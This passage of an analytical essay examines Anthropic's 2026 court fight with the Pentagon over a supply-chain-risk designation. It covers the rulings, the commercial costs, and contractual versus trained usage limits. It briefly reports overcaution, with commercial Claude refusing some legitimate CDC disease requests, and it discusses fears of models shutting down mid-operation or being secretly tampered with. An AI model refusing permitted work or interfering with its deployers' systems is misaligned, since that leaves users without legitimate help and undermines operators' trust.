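Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The company's strongest claim was retaliation. As in the rubbish-hauling case of 1996, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment. Lin found direct evidence of this in the officials' words. Hegseth had complained of Anthropic's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had cited its public statements in his memo as a reason to distrust it.

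The government could still have won by showing that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly, but Lin thought it had not shown this. The two limits had applied for about two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Lin found this hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

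She also ruled that the designation did not fit section 3252. In her view, Congress was concerned with covert attacks such as hidden malicious code, and a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms is not an adversary. The Pentagon had not explained, as required, why milder measures would fail. Its risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assigned it to an intelligence official. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin also held that the government had violated the company's right to due process by punishing it without notice or a chance to respond.

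Anthropic lost one argument, which relied partly on *Youngstown*, the steel seizure case. Lin held that the company had not proved that the president lacked authority to order every agency to stop using its products. She also left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

### The Washington ruling

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which is hearing the case under the 2018 law, ruled the other way in April and declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having courts manage how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

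On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon "had ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a risk covered by the law, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He gave weight to Hegseth's "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down unexpectedly and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

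Both judges had raised similar concerns at the May hearing. Katsas said the model was "still unpredictable", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms and not from its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). On this view, Anthropic would have faced the same designation if Amodei had refused without speaking publicly.

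Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading the 2018 law as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She said the law's history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

The two courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about what the law covers. They are less likely to both be right about retaliation, since they were judging much the same conduct by the same officials. Lin has the better argument about the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, which went far beyond replacing a supplier whose terms the Pentagon disliked. The majority's view is more plausible for the narrower designation, because contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the Pentagon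 and officials needed some way to remove it from those too. But Michael's email of March 4 is awkward for the government in either case.

The majority's ruling is weakest in its reading of the 2018 law. A buyer can see from a published contract term what uses are prohibited, whereas sabotage and data theft depend on the buyer not knowing. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

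If the ruling stands, a use restriction can count as a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that this leaves contractors uncertain about what might get them excluded. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. The ruling may also encourage companies with moral limits to avoid military work entirely, because a company that never supplied the Pentagon has no product for officials to remove.

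On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*.

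The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. In three major cases since 2018, the full court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are limited evidence for a prediction. The designation remains in force in the meantime.

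### What rivals and employees did

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's announcement, with technical safeguards in place of Anthropic's contractual limits. Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that the press later obtained. His judgment deserves somewhat less weight because he was describing a competitor on the day he lost the government's business, but OpenAI had a similar interest in presenting its safeguards as adequate.

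Some technology workers sided with Anthropic against their own employers' commercial interests. Employees signed open letters about military AI, and 38 people from major AI companies told Lin's court that the punishment would "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers. A group from OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Washington.

In 2018, Google's staff forced the company out of a contract. There is little sign that the employees of 2026 changed what their companies sold to the Pentagon. They were also asking for something different, since the court brief they signed supported another company's right to refuse and did not require anything of their own employers.

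### What refusing cost Anthropic

Anthropic told Lin that if the measures took full effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. It expected its total revenue for 2026 to fall by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons.

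Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, lawyers advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. That advice could hurt Anthropic more than the designation itself, because cautious contractors may give up uses of Claude that remain lawful.

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 despite the exclusion. The company had said that the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damaged its reputation ahead of the offering, Reuters reported in September. Before the listing, the government had told Lin that Anthropic's growing revenue and valuation showed that the government's measures had done little harm. She gave this little weight because she had blocked those measures since March and the company could still sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for unrelated work. A smaller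 developer might have lost its customers before a judge could act.

### Can the government get the same thing elsewhere?

Constantin reports that by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work from Claude to other suppliers and expected to finish that month. Anthropic was therefore more like Henry Ford, whom the government soon replaced, than like Occidental and Mobay, which the government did not replace in time.

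A replaceable developer's refusal will seldom stop a use of AI, but it can keep the developer out of the work and may draw public attention to it. Being replaceable also gives the developer some protection, because the government has less reason to compel a company it doesn't need. Hegseth weakened his own case for drastic measures when he told Amodei that he had many other vendors.

A developer's bargaining position can change with each new model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos and offered it to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, reportedly began deploying it that month, while the department was defending the designation in court. A developer whose model is clearly the best can bargain harder for a while, but it should expect officials to reconsider using the DPA.

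The refusals that most obstructed a government came from several companies at once, as with the Clipper chip and thionyl chloride. AI developers could each publish similar limits before the next negotiation, so that the Pentagon could not get better terms by changing supplier. They would need to decide separately, because competitors that agree on whom to supply may violate antitrust law. Competition for government contracts makes these limits unlikely to last unless customers or employees also demand them.

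### Does the maker keep control after the sale?

AI can resemble an engine or a telephone network, depending on how the developer supplies it. A company cannot take back an engine it has sold when it dislikes how the buyer uses it. Telephone companies had to keep running their networks, so officials needed their help for every wiretap. An ordinary customer uses Claude on computers that Anthropic or its partners run, and Anthropic can change the model or cut off access.

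Claude was closer to an engine on the Pentagon's classified systems, because Anthropic supplied a fixed copy of the model and afterwards could not see the military's requests, alter the copy or shut it down. Michael had assumed otherwise in his memo, but by the time Lin ruled, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation.

The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly tamper with the next version. This concern is more serious, because an old copy of an AI model soon falls behind newer ones. The Pentagon tests each version before using it, but nobody can fully inspect how a large model makes its decisions. Crypto AG is a precedent for such tampering, since its secret owners weakened the encryption machines it sold.

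The comparison fails on secrecy. Crypto AG's owners hid their purpose, while Anthropic had put its limits in writing and offered to help the Pentagon stop using Claude. The government identified no evidence that Anthropic had tampered with a model or planned to. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other model whose workings are hard to inspect, so the dispute was about whether officials trusted Anthropic.

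East Kilbride is a better precedent for the ordinary risk of depending on a supplier. Chile owned its jets but depended on one Scottish factory to service their engines. A military that owns a copy of an AI model may similarly depend on the developer for fixes and new versions. Unlike a jet without an engine, though, the old copy would keep working.

A developer could reduce this fear before signing a contract by promising that the military's copy has no remote switch, giving outside testers access to each new version, and guaranteeing support for a fixed period after any dispute. The government has begun to impose part of this. In June 2026 a presidential memo barred vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the armed forces depend on unless the government approves. A developer can accept that rule and still decline to supply the next model.

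### What the military risks by relying on a restricted product

AFPI, a think tank aligned with the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in Washington. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a company cannot expect the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". An article on the legal site Lawfare found serious legal problems with the designation, but still accepted that Claude raised concerns about the reliability of its vendor.

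Suppose a warship uses an AI model to sort incoming radar contacts, and missiles are arriving too fast for a sailor to approve each shot. Shooting down a missile kills nobody, but one of the contacts might be an aircraft with a crew. A contract that bans "lethal autonomous warfare" does not clearly settle whether the ship may let the software fire. The captain has only seconds to decide, too little time to ask a lawyer, and could lose the ship by interpreting the ban too cautiously.

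The Pentagon had some reason to think that Anthropic wanted a role in such decisions. Michael said the company's leaders told him at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. If his account is accurate, Anthropic may have meant to be flexible, but a commander should not have to call a company during an attack. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in approving operations.

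An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in one operation in a conversation with another Pentagon supplier. The company did nothing to stop that use, and Amodei told officials he had no objection to it. Even so, an officer planning the next operation could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would object to that one.

Removing a product that is already in use takes time. Hegseth allowed up to six months for this, and in September some classified work still depended on Claude. The military had also obtained Claude through other companies, so a restriction could affect users who had never negotiated with Anthropic.

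These are good reasons for the Pentagon to reject a restricted product, to keep a second supplier ready, and to make contractors disclose restrictions on anything they build into military systems. They also give it a fair case for removing Claude from systems where it has not accepted the terms. But they do not explain why the housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop an aircraft maker from using it to answer emails from civilian customers. Anthropic could not have disrupted a military operation through either of these uses.

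### Are the limits in the contract, the training or the design?

Anthropic's two limits on the military were purely contractual. The company could not enforce them through the technology or see whether the Pentagon was following them. If officials had broken the agreement, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak. Polaroid had a similar problem with its South African distributor.

A contractual limit has an advantage for the military, because the software keeps working regardless of whether lawyers think a use breaches the contract. Katsas's fear that overly constrained models will shut down unexpectedly fits limits that the developer trains into the model so that it declines certain requests. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests, presumably because questions about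 dangerous diseases can resemble attempts to make a weapon. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem.

Trained limits do not depend on the customer's honesty, but they can block legitimate work and miss harmful work. A model that processes one request at a time may be unable to distinguish analysis of one suspect's movements from analysis of a whole city's. Officials also worry about undisclosed limits. At a July hearing that Roger Parloff covered for Lawfare, the government raised the possibility that some were built into the product. A developer should therefore give a military customer a full list of what its model will refuse, and let the customer test the model before anyone relies on it.

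OpenAI intended its safeguards to work partly this way. The Pentagon accepted them but treated Anthropic's written terms as a threat, which is odd because a technical safeguard is more likely to interrupt an operation. The Pentagon probably made this distinction because OpenAI accepted the principle of all lawful uses. If OpenAI's safeguards block something lawful, the Pentagon can demand a correction. Anthropic's terms would have given the Pentagon no such right, even though the company had less practical ability to interfere.

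Encryption makers had a third option: they could design a product so that they couldn't help even if ordered to. AI developers have no close equivalent. Apple can leave the keys on its customers' phones, but an AI model that can summarise a thousand intelligence reports can also summarise records of ordinary citizens. A developer can make misuse harder by not building connections to weapons or bulk data, but a capable contractor could add them, so the developer can fully refuse by design only by not supplying the model.

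These differences also affect what the government could compel. A DPA order to supply Claude Gov on new terms would have required Anthropic to change a contract, and the government could argue that the product was the same. An order to remove trained refusals would have required the company to build something new. Apple objected to a similar demand from the FBI in 2016, but that case involved a different law and ended without a final ruling. A developer would therefore be in the strongest legal position if it sold the restricted version as its regular product from the start and kept no unrestricted version that the government could order it to hand over.

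### Does the objection rest on law, morality or reliability?

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits, and they resemble different precedents. It objected to autonomous weapons largely because of reliability. Amodei said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks dependably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. David Parnas had objected to the missile shield's software on similar grounds. Neither he nor Anthropic opposed all military work.

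Officials can answer an objection about reliability by saying that they will test the system themselves, as they do with every other weapon. Neither side's tests are enough alone, because the developer knows how its model fails and the military knows more about the conditions in which it would use the weapon. Models are also improving quickly, and a company whose only objection is reliability will have to drop it when the tests come out well, or admit that it had another reason.

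A developer can avoid this embarrassment by publishing its standard early. It might say it will lift the restriction when a model makes no more errors than trained soldiers in agreed tests, including tests in which an opponent tries to deceive the model. If the company would refuse even then, because it thinks a person should make every decision to kill, it should say so at the start.

Anthropic's limit on surveillance was mainly moral. It argued that AI changes what the government can learn about Americans from data it may already lawfully collect. If anything, the objection would be stronger with a model that worked perfectly. Qwest is only a partial precedent, because it seemed willing to help the NSA if officials found a lawful way to proceed. The Pentagon offered Anthropic an assurance that its use would be lawful, and Anthropic refused because it did not think that was enough.

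This puts Anthropic closer to Phil Zimmermann, who created PGP because he feared what a future government might do. The democratic objection is also strongest here, because a company is substituting its judgment for the legislature's on what the government may do to citizens. Anthropic's best reply is that Congress had never decided the question, but that reply will no longer hold once Congress decides it.

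A narrow definition matters more for a moral limit than for a technical one, because no test can settle a disagreement about what a moral limit covers. "Mass surveillance" could mean tracking everyone in a city for a year or searching one day's phone records near a bombing. A contract could instead specify the data, the number of people, the legal authority required and what happens in an emergency. The Pentagon might still reject those terms, but it would know what it was rejecting. If it then punished the company, a judge could more easily tell whether the reason was the terms or the company's criticism of the government.
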